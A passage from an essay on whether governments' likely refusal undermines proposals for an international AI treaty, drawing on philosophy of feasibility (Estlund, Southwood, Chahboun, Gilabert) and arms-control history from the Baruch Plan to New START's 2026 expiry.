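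Each government has a more respectable excuse in the other's refusal. Washington cannot bring about a joint treaty if Beijing will never take part, and the same is true for Beijing if Washington won't. But whether this excuse holds depends on how the other government would respond to a serious attempt. In the invented example, a government that tries has a 4.5% chance of success if its rival is unmoved and a 45% chance if the attempt makes the rival much more willing. A government that has never offered a mutual limit with inspections has little evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

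## Whether infeasibility defeats an ideal institution

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* defines world government as all humankind united under one common political authority. Its supporters hope, among other things, that it would end war between states. An older version of the entry reports the common objection that the difficulties of establishing “authoritative hierarchies” above the level of states are insurmountable. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi (2025) disagrees in *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think*. But even if the sceptics are right and world government will never happen, it might still be the best arrangement, and states might still be wrong to refuse it.

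### What “ought implies can” rules out

Philosophers who think that infeasibility refutes an ideal usually appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which they trace to Immanuel Kant. According to this principle, nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Someone who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though they may have a duty to call for help.

The principle rules out less than it seems to, because people may be able to do something that they will almost certainly not do, as Brennan and Southwood's example of the lazy father shows. In *Utopophobia*, the philosopher David Estlund (2014) adds that an act does not get harder as it gets less likely. He could easily dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, so even if there were no chance that he would, that would not show that he can't. People confuse being unable to do something with being certain not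 to do it because "impossible" can mean either.

Low odds of success do not always cancel a duty either. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on the first try. With one chance in 52, it would be odd to say that you are able to draw that card or have a duty to draw it, but you certainly have a duty to pick a card.

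Estlund distinguishes being able to do something from being able to get others to do it. If a teenager preens in front of the mirror every morning, his parents may be unable to get him to school on time, but the school's rule applies to the boy, who could easily be punctual. Similarly, a principle that all states ought to form a common government applies to the states, so an adviser's failure to persuade them does not refute it, even if nobody could get them all to merge. It is less clear whether nearly two hundred states with no way of deciding together can do anything jointly. Lawford-Smith's example of the vineyard workers who will not cooperate suggests that they cannot.

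### Standards that nobody will meet

Estlund uses the difference between ability and likelihood to defend demanding theories of justice. Critics often object that people will never behave as such a theory requires, and he replies, "I never said they would." A theory of justice describes what a just society would be like, and it can be correct even if no such society will ever exist. Practically everyone tells lies they shouldn't, but we don't conclude that lying is fine, and Estlund sees no reason to treat moral principles about politics differently. He calls a theory *hopeless* if people could meet its standards but never will, and he blames the people rather than the theory.

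He adds that nobody is completely realistic. A completely realistic theory would recommend exactly what people will do anyway, so it could not criticise anything. Anyone who thinks voters are too selfish or a law is too lax already accepts a standard that somebody fails to meet.

Estlund distinguishes his view from *ideal theory*, which sets aside some facts about how people behave. John Rawls, for example, chose between principles of justice by asking how each would work if everyone complied with it. Conclusions that depend on such an assumption may not apply when it is false. The claim "if states were trustworthy, they should form a world government" implies nothing about what untrustworthy states should do. Estlund defends a stronger kind of claim, such as that states ought to be trustworthy and form a world government. This claim does not depend on states being trustworthy, and it implies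 that their untrustworthiness is part of what is wrong.

His defence has limits. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a standard is false if people cannot meet it or if it demands an unreasonable sacrifice. He also accepts that people have to plan around how others will actually behave, and that pursuing a hopeless ideal can be wasteful or even disastrous. So the likelihood of success matters when people choose practical goals. He denies only that a correct standard of justice must also be a suitable goal.

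### Southwood's criticism

Southwood, in *The possibility of wildly unrealistic justice and the principle/proposal distinction*, argues that this position is unstable. He examines the version in Estlund's 2020 book, also called *Utopophobia*, which combines three claims:

- A principle of justice can be valid even if there is practically no chance that people will comply with it.
- A principle of justice is invalid if people are unable to comply with it. Southwood calls this the attainability constraint.
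- A proposal that a state set up some institution is invalid if it is wildly unrealistic.

Southwood's argument against the attainability constraint starts from one of Estlund's examples. Bill is too selfish to dispose of his rubbish properly and will never seriously try. Estlund says that Bill ought to do it anyway, since otherwise his selfishness would excuse him. Southwood then imagines a second Bill, just as selfish, who has also programmed a powerful robot to stop him if he ever does try. This Bill would fail however hard he tried, so the attainability constraint implies that he has no duty to do it. But he made himself unable to do it purely out of selfishness, and it seems just as wrong to excuse him.

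Estlund could answer that a true "ought" must be one a person can use in deciding what to do, and that the Bill with the robot cannot sensibly decide to do something he is unable to do. But Southwood thinks people also cannot sensibly decide to do something if there is no chance they will do it. By that reasoning, the ordinary selfish Bill would have no duty either, and Estlund would have to give up the conclusion he cares about most.

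Alternatively, a true "ought" might be one that others can use in giving advice. Southwood suspects that people can legitimately recommend something wildly unrealistic as long as they add a fallback. A neighbour could tell Bill that he ought to dispose of his rubbish properly, but that if he won't, he should at least pay someone to clean up occasionally. If that is good advice, the requirement that proposals be realistic is too strict.

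None of this shows that a standard is false if people will not meet it. Southwood allows that Estlund might repair the position with a better account of how principles differ from proposals, but his example still makes inability a weaker excuse. Governments whose own arms races had made a common authority impossible would be in much the same position as the Bill with the robot.

### Ability, motivation and enforcement

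In *Three Feasibility Constraints on the Concept of Justice*, Chahboun (2016) distinguishes three readings of "can", each giving a different test for principles of justice. Chahboun applies these tests to the best circumstances people could realistically hope for, which may be much better than the present ones.

| Constraint | A principle of justice fails if | A principle requiring world government would fail if |
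|---|---|---|
| Ability | People could not do what it demands even if they tried and did not give up | No worldwide administration could work, however hard everyone tried |
| Motivational | Human beings generally could not bring themselves to do it | Human nature prevented people from accepting a common authority |
| Institutional | No coercive institution could make unwilling people do it | No worldwide authority could make dissenters obey |

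The tests become stricter down the table. Nobody can make people do what they are unable to do or cannot bring themselves to do, so anyone who accepts the institutional constraint has to accept the other two. A principle can pass the motivational test but fail the institutional one. For example, people could bring themselves to give some weight to strangers' interests in everyday decisions, but no institution could track all those decisions. Chahboun does not argue that any of the constraints is correct.

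The first two constraints do not support the refusal objection, because the United States and China could set up an inspectorate but are unwilling to, and nothing in human nature prevents their officials from accepting one. The objection has to rely on something like the institutional constraint, since its point is that nobody can make these two governments comply.

Even the institutional constraint does not fully support the objection. Chahboun asks whether an institution could secure compliance once in place, and says the institution fails if its opponents would overthrow it. A world government with an effective police force might pass this test even if every government today would vote against creating it. To show that a principle fails, the objector would have to add that the refusal would last even in the best circumstances people could hope for.

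The institutional constraint also, awkwardly, lets opponents of a principle excuse themselves by being stubborn. If a principle is invalid whenever nobody can force its opponents to comply, they have no duty to comply. Chahboun's best defence of the constraint concerns shared duties. If two people have a duty to move a dining table and one walks away, the other can't move it alone. People may therefore have no duty to do their share until they have some assurance that others will do theirs, and coercive institutions are one way to provide it. This argument seems right for a state that would disarm if its rivals did, but it does much less to excuse a state that would refuse whatever its rivals did.

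### Judging the world by an ideal

People use ideal institutions to judge existing ones, to set a long-term aim and to choose what to do next. Infeasibility affects these uses differently.

Someone who judges the present world by the ideal of world government might call it a serious defect that no common authority can stop states from attacking each other. That judgment can be correct even if nobody can create such an authority. Estlund gives a similar example in his book, which Southwood discusses. If a country's racist citizens would successfully resist equal civil rights, the state may be right not to impose those rights, but the society is still unjust. Gilabert explains that when people compare how desirable several arrangements are, they assume for that purpose that they could achieve any of them.

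In *The feasibility constraint on the concept of justice*, Anca Gheaus argues that people should be willing to call some situations unjust even when they cannot fix them, because doing so gives them an ideal to aspire to. This works only if people can never be certain what they could achieve together.

Southwood is more cautious. In *Feasibility as a Constraint on ‘Ought All-Things-Considered’* (2019), he criticises the common view that feasibility limits what people ought to do all things considered but not what they ought to do as a matter of justice, arguing that it leads to an implausible picture of how feasibility and desirability are related. In *Feasibility and social justice*, he argues that people make several kinds of claim about what justice requires, and that whether feasibility limits a claim depends on its kind. This dispute does not affect the judgment that a world with a common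 authority would be better than this one, because that judgment does not by itself give anyone a duty.

### Steering by an ideal

A long-term aim has to guide a series of decisions. If nobody reaches the aim, those decisions may leave people worse off than more modest ones would have. Some critics doubt that even achievable ideals are good guides.

The economist Amartya Sen objects that a picture of the perfectly just society does not help people choose between the imperfect options they have. Options fall short of the ideal in different ways, and the one closest to it may not be the best. In an example that Gilabert quotes, someone who prefers red wine to white may like a mixture least of all, although the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is.

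The philosopher Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), adds that people understand societies like their own much better than very different ones. The best improvement close at hand may also lead away from the ideal. Someone who pursues the ideal would then give up a fairly certain gain for a very uncertain one.

Gilabert replies to Sen that people should look at the principles that make an ideal institution attractive. A wine drinker who cares more about consistent taste than about colour will know where to rank a mixture of red and white. If supporters of world government mainly want peace, they can ask which available arrangement would do most for peace, even if it looks nothing like a world state. Gilabert thinks many socialists mistakenly treated central planning as the ideal itself. When planning proved inefficient and oppressive, people concluded that socialism had failed,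 although other designs might still have served its principles.

He also points out that what is feasible changes, partly because of what people do. They may therefore have *dynamic duties*, which are duties to change their circumstances so that they can later achieve what they cannot achieve now. For example, workers campaigned for the vote and then used it to press for minimum pay and safer workplaces.

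A dynamic duty can require a step that looks worse in the short term. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments could now create either courts to settle border disputes, worth 5, or a world parliament without powers, worth 3. The courts would never develop further, but the parliament might become a democratic world government, worth 20. If the parliament has probability *p* of doing so and otherwise stays powerless, its expected value is 20*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is above 5 when *p* is more than about 12%. So the parliament could be the better choice even if it would probably never gain any power.

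The answer can change if the parliament might also lead to disaster. Suppose it has a 30% chance of becoming a democratic world government and a 5% chance of becoming a tyranny, worth −100. Its expected value is then 0.3 × 20 + 0.65 × 3 − 0.05 × 100 = 2.95, and the courts are the better choice.

Gilabert acknowledges such risks, and the possibility that an intermediate institution becomes permanent and blocks further progress. He also warns that violating people's basic rights now for the sake of later benefits is sometimes unacceptable. But he thinks uncertainty is no reason to ignore the distant future, since leaving things as they are can have uncertain consequences too.

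If world government were certain never to happen, there would be no reason to aim at it, although working towards it might still do some good. But social science can rarely establish that an institution will never exist. Its findings describe how people have behaved under particular institutions and times, and a new institution would change some of those conditions. Historians can explain why earlier federations broke up, but treating those explanations as laws that would hold for every future federation requires a very controversial view of social science. Estlund observes that people usually doubted that the great social achievements of the past were possible. Social science is more useful for answering narrow questions about concrete policies, such as whether a particular tax would raise enough money.

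### The theory of the second best

Using an ideal to choose the next act is riskier, because achieving only part of an ideal can be worse than achieving none of it. An economy is fully efficient only if it meets several conditions at once. In their 1956 theory of the second best, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if something prevents one condition from holding, it is generally no longer best to meet the others. For instance, a monopoly usually produces less than competing firms would. If the monopoly also pollutes and the government cannot limit the pollution, breaking it up may do more harm than good, because the new firms will produce and pollute more.

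The same can happen with world government. Suppose it has two parts, in which countries give up their armies and a common authority protects them. These invented figures show how secure a small country would be:

| | Without a common authority | With a common authority |
|---|---|---|
| Countries keep their armies | 5 | 4 |
| Countries disarm | 1 | 10 |

Disarming and creating an authority to protect disarmed states would together double the country's security. But if countries disarm without the authority, any state that secretly rearms can dominate the rest. If they create the authority but stay heavily armed, it would cost money and could not stop anyone. Either change alone would therefore leave the country less secure than it is now. If states will never create the authority, it would be a mistake to disarm just because disarmament is part of the ideal.

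Estlund compares this to surgery. Like Professor Procrastinate, a surgeon has a duty to do both parts of the task. She ought to make the cut and sew up the wound, but ought not to make the cut if she is not going to sew it up. Similarly, states may have a duty to disarm and create a common authority, even though they should not disarm if they are not going to create it.

The theory shows that people have to check whether a partial step would help without the rest, not that partial steps usually do harm. Southwood points out that speed limits are worth having even if drivers never fully obey them, because getting close to full compliance has value. Similarly, a ban on slavery in half the world's countries would be a great improvement on no ban. Infeasibility defeats an ideal as a guide to the next step when that step is worth taking only if others complete the rest.

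### Infeasible and undesirable institutions

Some people would reject world government even if every state agreed to it. Kant feared that it would become a tyranny, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that people can now escape a bad government by moving to another country, but could hardly escape one that ruled the whole world.

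Imagining that every government consents helps separate these objections from the charge of infeasibility. The objection that states will refuse would no longer apply, but the fear of tyranny would remain and might even grow, since no independent state would be left to resist.

Other objections are harder to classify. According to the encyclopedia, Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that creating a world government might do more harm than the result could justify. This objection is strong if one state would have to conquer the others, but much weaker if all would join freely. Chahboun's paper suggests another complication. Suppose that an ideal includes both peace and personal freedom, and that a world government could keep the peace only by spying on everyone. Keeping the peace would then mean sacrificing freedom, so no institution could achieve the whole ideal, and the objection would be about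 feasibility after all.

Opponents of an AI oversight body argue both that powerful states will refuse it and that it would be a bad institution. Roberts and colleagues worry that large companies could capture a central agency, and showing that Washington and Beijing might accept the agency does not answer that worry. Nor does showing that the two governments will refuse it establish that it would be a bad one.

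### An AI treaty as a proposal

An AI treaty is mainly a proposal for what governments should do next, such as register chips and admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues at MIRI also offer their draft as an end goal, so it can serve as a long-term aim even while governments refuse to sign it. In either role, doubts about feasibility count more against a treaty than against a principle of justice.

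The principle that nobody should impose a serious risk of extinction on everyone else can be true even if every government ignores it. The MIRI draft is only one way to put that principle into practice, and another might work better. The draft's parts also depend on each other, as in the theory of the second best, because a halt in one country may do no good unless its rival halts too. A treaty must work in time, and it is specific enough that evidence about inspections and earlier treaties can count against it.

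An advocate therefore cannot defend a treaty just by replying, as Estlund does, “I never said they would.” That is a good answer to someone who denies that governments ought to control AI. But an American official who expects China to refuse needs to know what to do in that case, so the advocate should, like Bill's neighbour, recommend a fallback along with the treaty.

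## Arms control terms that were refused and later accepted

Some forecasts that a great power would never accept a control on its weapons have held for good, and others failed within a few years. This record is a partial test of the forecast that the United States and China will refuse an AI treaty. The American attempt in 1946 to put atomic energy under international ownership is the case that most supports the expectation of refusal.

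### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, its secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy on atomic energy. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal and guided by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The resulting Acheson–Lilienthal report assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb.

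Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the authority. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no government would be left with far more of them than its rivals if the system collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. They found that nobody made such radical proposals for any other weapon in the 1940s.

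President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States would eliminate its own bombs only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one.

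Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. National courts would punish violators, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

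Each government refused to be the first to give something up. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits. He said Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Wallace also thought the argument about the veto was pointless, because if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council.

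On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based on the American plan. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Gromyko objected that the control system lay outside the Security Council, that the veto proposals amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on the weapons should come first. The plan had failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

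A forecast of Soviet refusal in 1946 would have been right, but Baruch would not necessarily have succeeded by asking for less. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes was enough to make the talks fail. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. American officials saw little urgency because they expected to keep their monopoly for years (Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said twenty). And Soviet leaders would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to their state's survival. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without any outside control. No reduced version of Baruch's plan could have met that condition and still controlled anything. Gromyko's proposed ban was weaker in that it postponed all checks, and the United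 States refused it.

Baruch's handling of the talks probably reduced an already slim chance of agreement. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that he treated the smallest suggested change as an outrage, and that most of the commission's twelve members opposed his demand for an immediate vote. But his version was harder to accept than the consultants' mainly because it was more one-sided. A plan can impose strict controls without making one country reveal its secrets first.

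Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that proposals that normally look naive can become official policy when a new technology is spectacularly disruptive and a crisis has discredited ordinary politics. However, some of the powerful supporters of international control were not strongly committed to it, and some of them hoped to satisfy the public and then blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too much on a single case, and they list differences that could make AI harder or easier to control than atomic energy. For instance, AI has far more commercial value than atomic energy had and is harder to monitor, but they judged in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less opposed than in 1946.

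### The Washington Naval Treaty

A generation earlier, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit battleships, their most powerful weapons. In 1919 the United States had refused British requests to abandon a huge building programme. Japan was building too, and by 1921 its navy took about a third of the national budget.

In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised a conference in Washington by proposing in his opening speech that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building battleships for ten years and scrap 66 that they had built or planned, including 30 American ones. American and British tonnage would be equal, and Japan would have three tons for every five that each of them had. Japan's delegates insisted on seven tons for every ten. They accepted the lower ratio after the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of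 their islands in the western Pacific. The Americans were also reading Japan's telegrams and knew that the Japanese government would give way. The three countries, with France and Italy, signed the treaty on 6 February 1922.

In Leicht's account, the treaty was possible only once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. That seems right about the timing, but it doesn't explain why the governments agreed to scrap ships instead of just slowing construction. Hughes's opening offer is probably the reason they did.

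The treaty had no inspections, so it is weak evidence about them. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Even so, Finke notes that several parties violated the treaty, in spirit or outright, before Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. The limits lapsed two years later.

### The 1963 test ban

Negotiations for a ban on all nuclear tests began in 1958 and stalled over inspection. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet government considered this a cover for espionage, but in December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans, who had once asked for twenty, came down to seven in early 1963, and neither side would go further. Khrushchev complained that American officials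 had led him to think three would be enough, and he withdrew the offer.

Other countries could detect atmospheric nuclear tests from outside, for example by sampling the air for fallout, so a ban that allowed underground tests would need no inspectors. President Eisenhower suggested banning atmospheric tests in 1959, and John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did so again in 1961. Khrushchev rejected both offers. In August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties together, one banning all tests and the other allowing them underground, and the Soviet Union rejected both.

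The Soviet Union accepted the West's 1962 draft of a partial nuclear test ban within a year of refusing it. Negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963, used the draft as their basis and finished in under two weeks. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, many people were angry about radioactive fallout, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him a reason to improve relations with the West.

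The Soviet Union rejected even the weaker agreement for four years, contrary to the assumption behind the refusal objection. Dropping the inspections did eventually make agreement possible, which supports the objection's case for weaker proposals. But the concession had a serious drawback, because the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. States did not sign a ban on all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

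The comparable step for AI would be a limit that other countries could check from a distance, such as a cap on the number of large data centres.

### Soviet acceptance of inspectors

After Stalin, Soviet leaders continued to refuse to let foreigners check their armed forces at home. In 1955 Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal, which would have let each country photograph the other from the air. The nuclear agreements of the 1970s avoided the problem by relying on satellites.

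The refusal ended in Stockholm, where 35 countries had been negotiating since January 1984 about how to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely. NATO countries wanted the right to inspect military exercises. In August 1986 the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, announced at the conference that his government would agree. In September the conference adopted a document that let a country send up to four inspectors if it suspected an undeclared exercise. The host could not refuse and had to let the inspection start within 36 hours, though it only had to accept three inspections a year. American officers carried out the first inspection in the Soviet Union near Minsk in August 1987.

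Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and wanted to spend less on the military, which required agreements with governments that did not accept Soviet promises without verification. The Chernobyl disaster, which Soviet officials at first concealed, had also shown how much harm secrecy could do.

The Stockholm case bears directly on the claim that powerful states will never open secret sites to rivals. The Soviet Union still had plenty to hide when it accepted inspections in 1986, but its leaders had decided that something else mattered more than secrecy. However, the inspectors were observing troops and tanks in field exercises, which revealed much less than an AI company would reveal by giving inspectors access to its models' weights.

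### The zero option and the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. On 18 November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its intermediate-range missiles.

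Under this proposal, known as the zero option, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy hundreds of missiles it already had, and in return the United States would have cancelled the deployment of missiles not yet in place. Many observers thought the proposal was meant to fail, and Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, opposed it because he thought it was impossible to negotiate. The Soviet Union rejected it.

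More modest offers also failed. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the Jura mountains that would have left each side with 75 missile launchers in Europe. Both governments rejected it. In March 1983 Reagan proposed equal numbers above zero, and the Soviet Union rejected that too. When the first American missiles arrived in November, the Soviet delegation walked out.

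Talks resumed in 1985. Gorbachev at first made any agreement depend on limits to American missile defences, but he dropped that condition in February 1987. By July he had accepted the removal of intermediate-range missiles worldwide and a class of shorter-range ones. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

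The inspection rules went far beyond Stockholm's:

- Inspectors checked each side's declared numbers at the start, watched the missiles being destroyed, and confirmed that bases had closed.
- Each side could then make short-notice visits to declared sites for thirteen years. It could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 altogether.
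- Each side could also keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and at Magna in Utah.

The Votkinsk factory still made a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, part of which looked much like part of an SS-20. Inspectors therefore measured large containers leaving the gate and later X-rayed them. The two governments solved the problem by letting inspectors come close enough to tell the two missiles apart. Koonin raises a larger version of this problem about AI, where permitted and forbidden work look alike from outside.

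Earlier in 1987 the United States had asked for the right to inspect almost anywhere. When Soviet negotiators showed they would accept very intrusive inspections, US officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors in American factories and intelligence sites, and the United States reduced its demand. A government can ask for inspections for years without deciding whether it would accept them itself.

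### Leaving treaties

States can also withdraw consent they have given. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, dismissed an American proposal to limit defences against nuclear missiles, because he could not see why anyone should object to defence. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited those defences. The United States withdrew in 2002. Finke quotes President George W. Bush's explanation that the treaty hindered protection against “future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks”. Bush also argued that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed.

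The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019. The United States had said publicly since 2014 that Russia was violating it with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked. The treaty's thirteen years of inspections had ended in 2001, as planned, so no inspectors could settle the dispute over the Russian missile. The United States left after six months' notice and tested a missile of the forbidden range about two weeks later.

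New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump refused, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

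Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked about a future deal. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good") cited a source who said that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. A Russian ambassador said in July that Washington had confirmed it was ready to put warheads from its reserves back into service and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). Russia has an interest in blaming the United States, so the ambassador's claim is best read as an accusation.

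In November 2026 Trump met Putin and Xi in Shenzhen. His administration had surprised many observers by pressing for talks there on nuclear reductions (Höller, *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi*, 2026). The three leaders declared that a nuclear war “cannot be won and must never be fought” and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and did not mention negotiations to reduce their arsenals. China has always refused to join Russia and the United States in three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The Arms Control Association notes that the three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results.

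New START is the case here that best supports the advice to ask for less. Russia offered a modest measure, and the United States declined it in favour of a larger agreement that China was known to oppose. By December the United States had neither. But it is uncertain how much the larger aim was to blame, because a government that no longer wants limits may ask for a better agreement as a polite way to refuse.

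### Waits, causes and missing cases

| Term | Refused | Accepted | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership of dangerous atomic plants | 1946 | Never | – |
| Inspectors checking Soviet forces at home | 1946 | 1986 | 40 years |
| Ban on all nuclear tests | 1962 | Signed 1996, never in force | 34 years |
| Removal of all intermediate-range missiles | 1981 | 1987 | 6 years |
| Limits on missile defences | 1967 | 1972 | 5 years |
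| Ban on tests except underground | 1959 | 1963 | 4 years |
| Limits on battleships | 1919 | 1922 | 3 years |

These cases refute the claim that a great power that refuses a control will never accept it. But most of them are famous because a government changed its mind, so they can't show how often refusals end. A fair estimate would need a list of every serious proposal, including those that great powers never accepted. The list would be long, since arms control agreements are rare compared with the weapons that states could have limited. It would include the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no country with nuclear weapons has signed.

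Even the shortest wait lasted three years, which is discouraging for anyone who accepts Amodei's estimate that extremely capable AI could arrive within a year or two. But most of that time was spent waiting for governments to want an agreement. Once they did, the naval treaty took under three months, the test ban under two weeks, and the INF Treaty about ten months from the day Gorbachev dropped his condition. A refusal can therefore last for years and then end too quickly for officials to train inspectors.

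Something other than the proposal usually first prompted governments to change their positions. In 1921 the reason was mainly cost, and in 1963 it was probably mainly fear of nuclear war. In the 1980s it was a new Soviet leader, who also faced American missiles in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe list changes that might have saved international control in 1946, including a more accommodating Soviet leadership, equal military power, and policymakers who were far more worried about an arms race. By 1987 all three were present to some degree. This fits their view that the failure in 1946 was due more to circumstances than to the wording of the plan.

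### Whether the strong proposals helped

A strong proposal can precede an agreement without helping to bring it about. The zero option may have helped because it let Gorbachev accept an offer that NATO had already made in public. By 1987 some Western politicians had doubts about giving up the missiles, but their governments could hardly reject their own proposal. Zero was also easier to verify than a ceiling, because any such missile that inspectors found after the deadline was a violation.

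However, Gorbachev might have agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles even if Reagan had never proposed the zero option. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, beginning with steps that included removing American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. If Reagan had asked for equal ceilings from the start, the two leaders might have agreed on a ceiling in 1987, or on zero at Gorbachev's initiative. The zero option did not prevent agreement, although Haig and others had expected it to. It probably affected the treaty's terms more than the chance of reaching one.

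The test ban is better evidence than the Baruch Plan for preparing a fallback alongside the main demand. In 1962 the United States and Britain presented drafts of both a full ban and a smaller treaty, so they could keep asking for the full ban and still have the smaller treaty ready when Khrushchev changed his mind. States later adopted much less of the Baruch Plan. When they founded the IAEA eleven years after it, they gave the agency inspectors but not ownership of dangerous plants, and it is hard to say whether the plan made even inspections easier to agree on.

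In the successful cases, a government with something to trade made the proposal, and its bargaining power made other governments take the proposal seriously. Hughes could offer to scrap 30 American ships, and Reagan could withdraw missiles from Europe. Researchers and campaigners who draft AI treaties have nothing comparable to offer China or the United States. They can still prepare a text for a government that has that power, as the negotiators of 1962 did for those of 1963.

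## What weak and strong agreements achieve

Weakening a proposal to win signatures reduces what the agreement achieves, as the growth in nuclear testing after the partial ban of 1963 showed. An agreement's *depth* is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and its *participation* is how many of the states that matter join. Many scholars assume that deeper agreements attract fewer members.

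Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested whether deeper treaties attract fewer members, using more than 200 environmental treaties open to every country. They examined how each component of depth affected the number of states that ratified. Treaties with specific obligations, such as numerical targets, had fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Financial or technical help raised participation substantially, and procedures for settling disputes also raised it. The researchers concluded that policymakers “do not necessarily need to water down global treaties” to attract more members.

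If that holds for AI, an advocate who drops inspectors from a proposal may lose much of the treaty's effect and gain few signatures. But the data cover only treaties that negotiators managed to finish, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never produce one. By contrast, two members of the same team, Spilker and Koubi, studied 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries were less likely to ratify treaties classed as "hard". Countries were also less likely to ratify when their legislature had to approve a treaty by more than a simple majority, as the US Senate must. Counting ratifications also gives Iceland the same weight as China.

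### A treaty that enforces itself

No court can force the United States or China to keep an AI treaty, so each of them would have to be better off inside it than outside. The economist Scott Barrett modelled agreements of this kind in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). In the simplest version of the model, each state either complies or does not. Complying lowers a state's payoff by *c* but raises every state's payoff, including its own, by *b*. If *k* states comply, each of them gets *bk* − *c*, and every other state gets *bk*. The model assumes that *c* is larger than *b*, so a state acting alone never gains by complying, even though all of them would gain if everyone did.

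The states that sign decide together what to do. They gain from complying only if *bk* is greater than *c*, so the smallest group that can hold together is *c*/*b* rounded up to the next whole number. In this model no larger group is stable either. Suppose *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.4. Then *c*/*b* = 2.5, and the treaty has three members:

- Each member gets 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2.
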